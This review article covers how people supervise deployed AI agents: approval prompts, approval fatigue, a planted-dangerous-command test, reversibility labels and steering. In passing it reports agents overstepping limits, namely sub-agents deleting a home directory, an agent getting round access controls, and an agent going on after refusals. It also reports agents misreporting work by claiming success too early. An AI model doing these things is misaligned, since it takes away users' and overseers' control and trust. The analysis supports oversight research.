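# Human supervision of deployed AI agents, from approving actions to supplying expert judgement

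## What supervising a deployed agent involves

An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it act over many steps, for instance by running code, querying records or sending messages, whereas a plain chatbot only answers. Deploying an agent means putting it to work for real users. Supervising it covers everything people do to keep that work acceptable, from restricting what the agent may access and approving or refusing its actions to checking its results and correcting its mistakes. The task has grown with adoption. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), which presents a survey for the consultancy McKinsey, reports that 40% of respondents from organisations with revenues above $1 billion were scaling up their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%.

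### One task from start to finish

One example is an agent that prepares a clinic's requests for insurance approval. Many US health insurers pay for certain scans, drugs and operations only if the clinic asks first and shows that the patient needs them. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes a real system of this kind that follows a fixed sequence. It looks up the patient's coverage, reviews medical necessity, and then identifies risks. The clinic below is fictional, but its agent follows the same sequence.

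A nurse asks the agent to prepare a request for a spinal scan. The software around the model, called the harness, combines standing instructions, the nurse's request and a list of available tools into a text called the context, which is everything the model reads at each step. The model can only produce text, so it cannot open a patient record itself. It writes an instruction, in a set format, to run the coverage lookup for this patient. The harness runs the lookup and adds the result to the context, and the model then reads the whole context again and writes its next instruction. Each of these actions is a tool call, and a task is a chain of them that ends, in this case, with a draft request. Since every tool call passes through the harness, the harness can hold any of them until a person has looked at it.

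Suppose the insurer wants proof of six weeks of physiotherapy. The agent searches the treatment notes, finds nothing and drafts the request without the proof. The nurse knows that letters from outside physiotherapists are kept in a folder of scanned post, and tells the agent. It finds the letter and corrects the draft. The next morning, the agent makes the same mistake for another patient who needs the same scan.

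It does so because the correction existed only in the previous day's context. A model stores what it learned in training in its weights, the numbers that determine its output, and ordinary use doesn't change them. A new session starts with a new context, which will include the nurse's remark only if someone stored it and the harness retrieves it. A memory system handles this storage and retrieval.

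An organisation could instead change the model's weights by training it further, but few do. Of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed, 14 used models as the provider supplied them. Teams said that further training takes a lot of work, and that they have to repeat it when the underlying model changes. So corrections mostly accumulate as text. Among 33 deployed systems, about half had standing instructions of under 500 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), but 12% had more than 10,000. The interviews suggest that the long ones grew over time, as teams added guardrails, exceptions and policies. Where nobody stores anything, staff have to explain the context and their intent afresh for each use. *Agentic AI in Industry* (Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026), which draws on interviews with 16 practitioners in 12 companies, reports this in the seven companies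 that mainly used AI as an assistant, where the few small agent processes stayed ad hoc.

### Where a person can act

The nurse stepped in when the draft was done, but there were earlier chances.

Before any task begins, the clinic can limit the agent to reading records without changing them, or to drafting a request without submitting it. Six of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed allowed their agents only to read. A limit in the software is much stronger than an instruction in the context, such as "never submit without asking", because the instruction only makes the behaviour more likely and can drop out of the context. In *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (Lyu, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a builder of coding agents describes an agent that started several thousand sub-agents. Their contexts overflowed, the instructions disappeared, and the sub-agents deleted the user's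 home directory. Software limits can also fail. One team in the study by Pan and colleagues found that its agent could get around access controls where tools or documents had conflicting permissions.

A person can also approve a plan before the agent acts. The insurance system's developers did this once for all tasks by fixing the sequence of steps, and 16 of the 20 case studies worked similarly. An agent with more freedom proposes a new plan for each task, which someone has to read.

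While the agent works, the nurse can watch its tool calls and interrupt. This takes attention, and it helps most when an early mistake, such as looking up the wrong patient, would spoil everything after it. The harness can also stop before a particular call and show an approval prompt, which asks a person to allow or refuse that one action. A long run of prompts tends to produce approval fatigue, where people approve without reading. Afterwards the nurse can review the result, which is soon enough for a draft but may be too late for a request already sent to the insurer. Errors in those requests are also slow to surface. Pan and colleagues note that insurance agents get their feedback through financial losses or delays in a patient's approval. Last, someone can change what the agent will read next time, by adding a line about the folder of scanned letters.

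*Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how engineers build these agents, describes three common ways to supervise them. The harness may pause before every consequential action. It may let the agent act and show the result to a person before anything becomes final. Or it may let the agent run until a warning sign appears, such as sensitive data, an irreversible operation or low confidence. An organisation can choose a different one for each tool and task, so the review treats autonomy as a setting of the harness and not as a fixed property of the agent. In the survey behind *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 50.5% of software practitioners set limits beforehand, through configuration or written skills, and 30.8% review changes step by step. One interviewee disliked close review because it turned a user into "more of a maintainer of AI".

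Watching, approving and reviewing improve the task at hand, while a limit or a stored note affects every later task of the same kind. A stored note can therefore improve many tasks, or harm them if it is wrong.

### Who the person is

Three people may be involved in one insurance request. The nurse uses the agent, and the physician who signs the request is responsible for it. A billing specialist who has dealt with this insurer for ten years knows why its reviewers turn requests down. The specialist is the expert here, meaning someone who knows the work, whether or not they know how the agent works. One doctor may fill all three roles in a small practice, but in a hospital group the three may work in different buildings, and the specialist may never see a draft.

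The three coincide most often in software. A developer who asks a coding agent for a change usually knows the code and will have to defend the change to colleagues. Much of the research on supervision, including the interviews in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), studies people in this position. Its findings may not apply well to a clinic where the person who clicks "approve" lacks the specialist's knowledge.

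The user's duties also vary. Pan and colleagues asked the builders they surveyed which of four roles the users of their systems play, and let them choose several. An operator starts tasks, gives guidance and decides when a task is finished. An approver accepts a solution without necessarily helping to reach it. An observer checks that the system runs as expected, and an optimiser steps in to correct or improve it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, think current designs give too many of these duties to one person, who must pursue their own goal while also permitting actions, judging accuracy and foreseeing consequences. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for spreading the duties more widely. Developers would build the oversight interfaces and the mechanisms that make an agent pause for human input,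 and deployers (here, the clinic) would choose the forms of oversight and match them to the risk and reversibility of each action.

### Three meanings of "human in the loop"

People call nearly all of these arrangements "human in the loop," meaning that a person takes part in the system's work by approving, correcting or deciding. Mitchell and colleagues trace the phrase to three separate traditions, in which the person has different roles.

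In aviation, the human in the loop is an operator who prevents harm. A pilot monitoring an autopilot must know the current situation and be able to take over in time. In the debate over autonomous weapons, the human is an official who authorises an act, so that a person makes the grave decision and answers for it, even where the machine would have chosen correctly. In machine learning, the human is an annotator who labels examples or rates outputs to provide training data for a model. Annotators can work at their own pace and don't have to be present when the model acts. A single bad label among thousands usually does little damage.

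When the nurse approves a request, one click may have to serve as the last check against a bad submission, as the clinic's authorisation and, if the vendor collects such clicks, as training data. If the nurse clicks without reading, the clinic formally has its authorisation, but nobody has checked the request, and any training data the vendor collects now includes an unread draft marked as good. Mitchell and colleagues warn of this feedback loop, in which poor oversight feeds into training. A claim that an agent has a human in the loop is therefore hard to assess without knowing which of these jobs the human is doing and whether they have the time and knowledge to do it.

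The annotator's job is also different when an organisation does not retrain its model. An expert's answers can still shape the model's later behaviour, but they do so as examples, rules and notes in its context.

### How organisations supervised agents in 2025, and since

Pan and colleagues give the most detailed picture of 2025. Between April and November, they interviewed 20 teams and collected 306 survey responses from people who build agents. They kept the 86 responses about systems in production or pilot use. Of the 60 respondents who answered a question about autonomy, 68% said their agent runs at most ten steps before it needs user input, and 47% said at most four. The step counts were higher when the researchers included prototypes and research systems. They conclude that teams deliberately limit the autonomy of deployed agents to make them more reliable.

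An agent that finishes a short answer and waits for the next request looks the same in the step count as one that stops for a safety check, because the question was when the system requires user input.

About three quarters of respondents used human checking to evaluate their agents, though only 31 answered the question. The study's other well-known figure, that 74% of deployed agents "depend primarily on human evaluation", goes further than this result supports. Respondents could tick every method they used, so their answers don't show that they relied on human checking more than on anything else. In the same question, 52% ticked "LLM-as-a-judge", where a model grades the agent's output, and 39% combined this with human checks. The interviews give some support to the claim that teams depend primarily on people, since every interviewed team that used a model as judge also had people review.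 In the insurance system, among others, the judge gives each response a confidence score, and the team sends low-scoring responses to experts along with a random sample of high-scoring ones.

Pan and colleagues ask readers to treat their results as qualitative evidence about practice, not as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. They recruited respondents through Berkeley events and an online course, a practitioners' meetup and their own professional networks. The interviewed teams were mostly in the Americas and took part only where company policy allowed. Builders described their own systems, which the researchers did not audit.

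Later surveys asked different questions of different groups, so their results can't be compared directly with the earlier ones. LangChain, which sells tools for building agents, received 1,340 responses to its *State of Agent Engineering* survey in November and December 2025, 63% of them from technology firms. Reported use was 59.8% for human review and 53.3% for model judges, a much smaller gap than Pan and colleagues had found. *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key* (Salivio, 2026), published in June, describes a Stack Overflow survey of 1,100 developers and technology professionals. It found that agent use had risen sharply, while most organisations still limited agents' autonomy.

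The most similar later study outside software is *Putting agentic AI systems to work* (Rendtorff-Smith and Harayama, 2026), an OECD interview study from September 2026. It reports that none of its 25 organisations, in 11 countries, had deployed agents with unrestricted autonomy. Many used checkpoints, where the agent works alone up to a set point and then waits for review or approval. This sample is also limited, because the OECD approached 74 organisations to get 25 participants, nine of them Japanese, according to a Korean summary, *OECD, 25개 조직 인터뷰로 본 에이전틱 AI 도입 현황* (2026).

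Organisations appear to be moving away from checking each step, though the evidence is uneven. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports a trade-press survey from August 2026. Among respondents whose organisations deploy autonomous agents, 56% already let some changes to live systems through on automated checks alone, or planned to within a year. The July figure was 75%, and such a large change in one month makes both figures hard to rely on. AI companies have gone much further. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent work a week, and people review about 50 of those. That implies that people review around 0.0001% of all agent activity, or less.

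Much of this is due to the volume of work agents produce. Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues found that human evaluation was both the check companies trusted and the bottleneck, and that it became harder to sustain as agents produced more. The Singapore Consensus says that approving every action becomes impossible as chains of actions grow longer, and proposes relaxing approval requirements where an agent has proved reliable.

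A fraud-detection system gives the clearest example of what experts do once they stop approving actions. *Business Compromise Detection with Agentic AI and LLM-driven Knowledge Discovery* (2026) describes an agent that spends about three minutes per review gathering evidence on a business account before an automated stage decides the case. Humans review only a subset of managed accounts, where a false alarm would hurt a real business most. Experts now label cases and evaluate the system instead of making routine decisions, and engineers can refit the decision stage to fresh labels within minutes.

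Builders of coding agents also want their agents to have knowledge that nobody has written down. They told Lyu and colleagues that developers often don't record the reasons behind a design, so search tools can't find them. In the follow-up survey of 80 builders, 83.8% rated it effective to turn recurring knowledge into reusable skills, which are written procedures that an agent loads when it needs them. The survey recorded builders' opinions and didn't measure whether the agents made fewer mistakes afterwards.

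Together these cases suggest that the human part of supervision is shifting from judging single actions to supplying judgement the agent can reuse, though this has yet to be tested. Establishing it would require evidence that experts' knowledge reaches the agent in a form it follows, and that the agent then repeats fewer of the mistakes they corrected. A fall in the number of approvals would not be enough, since approvals also fall when people stop looking.

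## Approving each action before it runs

The most direct form of supervision is an approval gate, where the harness holds a tool call until a person approves or rejects it. Most of the evidence about how well gates work comes from coding agents, though one study below tested people outside the software industry.

### The gate, step by step

Suppose the clinic's agent has finished a draft and writes an instruction to submit it to the insurer. Before running the instruction, the harness checks it against permission rules that the vendor, the clinic or the nurse set up earlier. A rule can allow an instruction, block it or require the nurse's approval. The clinic might let the agent look up coverage freely, forbid it to delete records, and require approval for any submission. Under these rules, the nurse sees an approval prompt for the draft, and the agent waits for a response.

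Products differ in how often they ask for approval. In its Manual mode, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code stops before most actions that edit files, reach the network or run shell commands (typed instructions that start programs). Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, compared six coding agents and found that, by default, three asked before changing a file in the project folder and the other three did so without asking. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five commercial agents and found that users often had to choose between frequent prompts and automatic review by a model, with little information about how that model decided.

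The usual answers are to allow once, allow always, or refuse, as with permission prompts on a mobile phone. If the nurse allows the submission once, the harness runs it and prompts again next time. If the nurse chooses "always", the harness stores a rule, and later calls that match it run without a prompt.

The scope of that rule may not be obvious. In a prompt reproduced by Zhong and colleagues, a coding agent asks to replace one word in one file. One possible answer lets the agent use that editing command without asking again, even on other files. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) warns that grants of this kind silently widen what the agent may do. A prototype in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) limits each "always" to a stated boundary, while the ordinary version it was compared with gave unrestricted use of the tool. The narrower grant does less damage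 when someone clicks "always" only to get rid of the prompt, as 13 of the study's 16 participants said they did.

A refusal blocks one call, but the model receives that refusal as input and may then try to reach the same result another way. A developer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests from the coding agent Codex. After a while it stopped requesting approval and carried on, and the developer couldn't tell whether its new approach respected the refusals. The study recommends separate answers for "don't take this action" and "don't pursue this approach at all". In the clinic, a nurse who refuses access to a patient's psychiatric notes probably doesn't want the agent to find the same information in a discharge letter.

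Some harnesses also let the person change the call before it runs. LangChain's tools let a reviewer approve, edit or reject each call, and Amazon's Bedrock Agents can hand a call back to a person, who changes its details or adds missing information. If the agent is about to submit a request under last year's policy number, the nurse can type the right one and let it go through. If the nurse only refused the call, the agent would have to guess what was wrong. Editing also leaves an exact record of the correction, since the harness has both the agent's call and the nurse's version. But the nurse has to understand the call well enough to rewrite it.

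### What a 97% approval rate shows

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval.

Many users have also turned off some permission prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic adds that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow a programming-language interpreter, which is nearly the same thing because an interpreter will run whatever program the agent writes. It is unclear from the post whether these last two figures are percentages of all active users or only of those with rules. If they cover all active users, almost half have in effect removed the approval step for shell commands. Otherwise, about a quarter have. In addition,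 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts.

Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many people click through by reflex. The rate alone can't establish this, because most proposed actions are safe and a perfectly attentive person would approve them too. If 1 action in 100 were dangerous, that person would approve 99%. Someone who refused 3% at random without reading the prompts would approve 97% of all actions, including 97% of the dangerous ones. To tell good judgement from none, we would also need to know how many of the actions deserved a refusal.

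The figure for plans helps a little in interpreting the 97%, because it shows that users are willing to say no and aren't simply being polite or trusting the product blindly. But plans are also easier to disagree with. A developer may reject a plan because they prefer another design or have thought of something to add. They have no such reason to reject a command that lists the files in a folder.

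People's own accounts suggest that many don't read permission requests carefully. Of the 107 practitioners who answered the permission questions in *Let the Agent Do It?*, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skim them, and 20.6% approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after enough similar requests. Others blamed deadlines. The study therefore advises vendors not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference.

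Developers who carefully review an agent's code do not seem to take more care when approving its actions. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the others, a difference too small to be statistically reliable. Developers who inspected line-by-line changes were a partial exception, because they less often approved four of the more sensitive types of action, including destructive commands and access to secrets, without close review.

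Developers who knew about the dangers didn't review actions more closely either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, so it doesn't seem to be only that heavy users hear more stories and approve more prompts. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported approving more without close review, for six of the seven types of action. The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, and the survey can't show cause and effect. Still, it gives little reason to expect that warning people about risks will make them read prompts.

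### The test with planted commands

To measure attention, researchers need prompts whose right answer they already know. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what the testers knew as a coding study. They worked in an environment set up for the purpose and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, even if approved. Anthropic gave the same commands to its automated check, a second model that reviews actions in place of the user.

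The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the check blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, while people refused only 6 that the check had allowed.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

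The table shows that a person adds little to the check. If either could stop a command, together they would have stopped 943, only 6 more than the check alone, raising the total from 89.0% to 89.6%. People were less likely to refuse the commands that the check missed than those it blocked (5% compared with about 15%), so they did little to fill its gaps.

Testers also refused fewer dangerous commands later in a session. They refused about 17% of those that came early and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. This fits approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the decline comes from comparing different people rather than tracking the same person over time. Fatigue also can't be the main explanation for the poor result, because testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands even early in a session.

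The 13.6% may not hold for real work, because the testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command destroyed the files. A developer protecting months of work may look harder, or may be more absorbed in the task and look less. Each tester got only one planted prompt, so the results can't show whether a few people are reliably careful or everyone catches the occasional command. The study also reports only on dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how often the people or the check would have stopped something harmless. Anthropic ran the study on its own product and published it to justify making the check the default for individual and team subscribers. Even so, these doubts would not easily reverse a gap as large as 800 to 6. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems, though the study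 doesn't show how well they would do it.

People did better in an experiment outside software. For *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recruited people who didn't work in the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 served the user's goals and 7 went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions but allowed 94.1% of the actions the task required.

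The conditions in Yan's study were much easier than in the coding study. There were only 18 prompts, each described the action in plain language, and more than a third of the actions should have been refused. The two studies also counted different kinds of mistakes, since an unrequested lounge pass wastes money but does no serious harm. Yan's result suggests that people can review actions usefully when they understand the prompts and the right answer is often no, although participants still approved about 40% of the actions that overreached.

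Another group of 35 wrote standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and private information. This cut their prompts from 18 to an average of 10.9, but they blocked only about 40% of the overreach. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions until the prompts appeared. They then approved two thirds of the overreach prompts they saw, compared with 40% in the group that saw every action. Yan assigned some of the rule-writers separately, after the initial random assignment, and it is unclear from the experiment why they were more lenient. The results do show that cutting the number of prompts isn't enough to make people careful with the rest.

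### Why a prompt is hard to judge

An attentive person can also misjudge an approval prompt, because the text often doesn't show what the action will do. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, one of the least informative formats in use.

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents damaging or leaking files, or of flaws that could let them do so. Most came from the bug-report pages of coding tools. Failures in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let actions run without a prompt, and in 31, the prompt was uninformative (a few reports involved both). Some of these prompts showed long chains of commands that few people could follow. Others looked simple. For example, approving a short request to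 run a project's setup script authorises everything in the script, which the prompt doesn't show. A command's effect can also depend on the folder it runs in and the files there.

Shortcuts are a sensible way to save attention when reviewing requests, but they work only if the dangerous part is visible. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 31.8% of respondents said they check which file a request names, and 25.2% said they concentrate on the command or title. Three quarters look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% do so when a request is unexpected. One interviewee approved an action expecting one thing and saw the agent do another. Another gave an agent access to a whole workspace to change one project, and it changed others too. The agent stayed within its permissions, but they covered more than the developer wanted done.

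Mistakes in approving actions can be hard to undo. In the reports collected by Zhong and colleagues where recovery could be judged, 40% of the harm was permanent, 29% took substantial effort to repair, and 31% was easy to undo. In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong.

People seldom post about sessions in which nothing went wrong, so these reports can't show how often agents cause damage or how often an approval prompt prevents it. They are useful for showing how approval fails. An agent also did much of the labelling, which the researchers then reviewed by hand.

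### Showing consequences and reversibility

If people can't see what an action will do, better approval prompts might help. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested this for actions whose harm depends on earlier steps. In its example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file, and several steps later asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved this recipient, the tool is permitted and the file name is ordinary, so a prompt that shows only the last step gives the user no reason to refuse.

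Their interface takes its facts from a recorder that logs the agent's tool calls, so it doesn't depend on the agent's description of its work. Software tracks which files were used to make which others. The prompt shows the user's original restriction, the exact file and recipient, and a short statement of the combined effect, which in the example is that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows. The reviewer can open the logged events behind that statement. The prompt doesn't label the action a violation, so the reviewer still has to decide.

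The researchers compared this design with three simpler ones. They split 80 volunteers evenly among the four interfaces. Each volunteer judged six harmless requests and six that broke the user's restriction.

| What the prompt showed | Violations approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
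| Details, restriction and full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The consequence statement seemed to help further, but this is much less certain. After adjustment, the organised prompt reduced approved violations by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. Both groups approved 7 out of 30 violations that depended on a chain of several steps. Approvals of harmless requests also fell, but by far less, so people weren't refusing everything.

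Half of the requests in this study were violations, and reviewers who rarely see one may stop reading even a good prompt. A clear statement may also persuade people when it is wrong. Hossain and colleagues name this risk, but they didn't test how reviewers respond to a false summary. The extra information also slows reviewers down. At the median times in the table, 100 prompts would take about 27 minutes with the short description and 55 minutes with the consequence statement. Anthropic says developers have to make dozens or hundreds of such decisions a day when prompted.

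A prompt could also show whether the person can undo the action, as *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends. A delete command needs more care when it removes the only copy of a file than when there is a backup. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes a five-class scale, with software assigning a class to each call before it runs. R0 covers actions that only read. R1 means that the user can restore the earlier state exactly, and R2 means that a small, acceptable difference will remain. R3 is the default for destructive changes that stay inside one system, and R4 covers effects that nobody can take back, such as sending a document to an outsider. By default, calls rated R2 or above need approval, and an unfamiliar tool counts as R4.

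An action counts as exactly restorable only if someone saved the earlier state in full, the user can put it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. In the paper's experiments, a simple "undo" that restored a saved copy of a file brought back the original text but erased what another person had written since. Merging the two versions worked when the changes were in separate paragraphs, but a person had to resolve overlapping changes.

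The scale didn't reduce the number of prompts. In recordings of 1,209 ordinary agent runs, the main version of the gate would have produced 1,904 prompts, compared with 1,895 for a simple rule that separates reading from writing. The labels are still drafts. When one author reviewed 148 tools with an AI system's help, only 75 of the ratings matched the existing label, and most of the others were more cautious than the label. No one in the study made approval decisions with the labels in view, so we don't yet know whether they improve people's judgement.

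Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a system that lets an agent run a command without anyone having to predict its effects. It keeps every change in a separate layer and leaves the original files alone. After each command, the agent can see which files changed and go back a step. At the end, the user sees which files were added, changed, renamed or deleted, and accepts or discards the changes. In 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8. In the other 3, the agent took the changes to be part of the job, but the system still held them for the user to review. The test doesn't establish whether users would have rejected them. On 112 routine tasks, agents using YoloFS matched the 99% success rate of ordinary agents and interrupted the user less often.

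The approach works for changes to files because the computer can hold them back. It can't make an agent forget a password it has read, so YoloFS still requires approval before the agent opens sensitive files. It also can't recall a request that has gone to the insurer, so the clinic would still need someone to review that request before it is sent.

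## Steering an agent while it works

People who tire of approving an agent's every action often start to supervise it more loosely. They agree on a plan with the agent, let it work, interrupt when something looks wrong, and answer its questions. At the clinic, the nurse might accept a short plan for the scan request, turn to other work, and come back when the agent reports that it can't find proof of physiotherapy.

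*Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a Microsoft research system that works this way on tasks involving websites and files. When a user enters a task, a coordinating agent called the orchestrator writes a plan that lists the steps and names a specialised agent for each. The user can edit the plan or ask for another, and work starts only after the user accepts one. The orchestrator then hands out the steps in order, checking throughout whether the current step is complete and whether the plan still makes sense. The user must also approve any new plan, and can take control of the browser at any time. The orchestrator can ask the user for help, but it is instructed to try the other agents first.

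The system reserves approval prompts for actions that are hard to undo. Its developers sorted action types into three groups. Uploading a file always needs approval, and scrolling a page never does. For actions in between, such as clicking a button, a second model determines whether approval is needed.

These controls help only if the user notices that something is wrong, as Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*. They asked 12 employees of a large technology firm to run three tasks at once in Magentic-UI. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Of the 12 attempts that finished, 10 gave a wrong answer, although users could edit the plan and take over the browser. Eight participants said they wanted to leave the agent running while they did something else, which would make it harder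 to catch a mistake early.

### What users do as they gain experience

The largest study of this style of supervision is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). It uses records from Claude Code, where Anthropic can follow a session from start to finish, and compares users who signed up after 19 September 2025 by how many sessions they had completed. Users with fewer than 50 sessions ran Claude Code on full automatic approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% among users with about 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or the user stops it.

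Anthropic concludes that users change how they oversee agents as they gain experience. Beginners check each action beforehand, so they have little reason to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent run and step in when they need to, which Anthropic takes as a sign of active monitoring.

Most turns are too short for much monitoring. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and this barely changed during the study. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

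Anthropic saw a similar pattern among customers who build their own agents on its models. It used a model to estimate that people were involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex ones. Both figures are upper bounds, because the model sometimes counted human involvement where there was none.

Anthropic also had a model group the reasons for 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns. These were the most common:

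| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why the user interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | The user had enough help to carry on alone | 7% |
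| To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% | The user wanted to take the next step personally | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

### Other explanations for the rise in interruptions

The increase in automatic approval may partly reflect people switching to a setting they already wanted, rather than gaining trust in the agent. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that step-by-step approval was the default at the time. Someone who wanted the agent to have more independence from the start, but took a few weeks to change the setting, would contribute to the increase. Anthropic mentions this possibility itself. The default has since changed, so the same measurement today would start from a different point.

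The setting also affects interruptions. A user who approves each action can stop a bad one by refusing it, but once the prompts are gone, the user has to interrupt the agent instead. The interruption rate could therefore rise even if users paid only as much attention as before, or somewhat less. Ruling this out would require the total of refusals and interruptions at each level of experience, but Anthropic reports only the interruptions.

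Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges in a footnote, and in its data, people interrupt more on complex work. The most experienced users may have been different from the start. To reach 750 sessions in the five months between the sign-up cut-off and publication, someone had to start about five sessions a day, which most users don't do. The study doesn't report whether these heavy users already interrupted more in their first weeks.

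Users' reasons for interrupting weaken the monitoring explanation a little further. In only 37% of interruptions did users supply context, correct the agent or change the requirements. In many of the others, they were tired of waiting or already had what they needed. Anthropic doesn't break the reasons down by users' experience, so it is unclear which kind of interruption became more common.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that users stay involved. It analyses almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted 4.5% of turns, but they pushed back after about 46% of their prompts by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. They pushed back about as often when the agent had written more than 99% of the code they kept. Even users who leave nearly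 all the coding to the agent seem to look at its work, or at least notice when it fails.

Most steering happens between turns, and pushback was about ten times as common as interruption. This makes sense because the median turn in this dataset lasted about 20 seconds, so users lose little by waiting for it to end, but waiting is a poor way to supervise a turn that lasts most of an hour.

Together, the two studies make it unlikely that experienced users stop supervising their agents, but they can't show how many mistakes those users miss. Researchers could measure this by planting mistakes in longer runs, as Anthropic planted dangerous commands in its test of approval prompts.

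### What people correct

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied what developers objected to when they pushed back. They used a model to search 20,574 coding sessions, some from an earlier release of the SWE-chat data, for cases where a developer objected to something the agent had done. They kept 16,118 of these cases, each of which could fall into more than one category. In 38%, the agent had broken an explicit instruction. In 27%, it had misread what the developer wanted, for example by building a page that scrolls forever when the developer had asked for pagination and meant numbered pages. In 23%, it had misreported its own work, often by announcing success too early.

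Much of steering therefore consists of repeating what the agent has already read. Broken instructions accounted for 49% of episodes with agents that run in a command line and 32% with agents built into a code editor. An agent may not follow a plan even after the user has accepted it.

In the study, 91% of the episodes with a visible resolution required an explicit correction from the developer. But only 9% of all episodes had a visible resolution, and the study included an episode only if the developer objected. It left out cases where an agent noticed and fixed its own mistake before anyone complained, so the 91% doesn't measure how often agents correct themselves.

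### When the agent asks

The agent can also start the exchange by asking a question. Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Baumann and colleagues found that Claude Code asked less often than users interrupted, in only about 3% of turns, which they note is much lower than Anthropic's figure. The two studies cover different users and months and may count questions differently, so the disagreement remains unresolved.

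Neither rate shows whether the agent asks at the right moment. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested this in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* with 300 programming and database tasks that strong models can usually solve. They removed or muddled three to five pieces of essential information in each task. One database question asked for the number of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". The agent could ask a simulated person, a language model that supplied a missing fact only when asked about it. The table shows the share of tasks each model solved in at least one of three attempts, first with all the information provided and then when it had to ask.

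| Model | Database tasks, all information given | Database tasks, must ask | Programming tasks, all information given | Programming tasks, must ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
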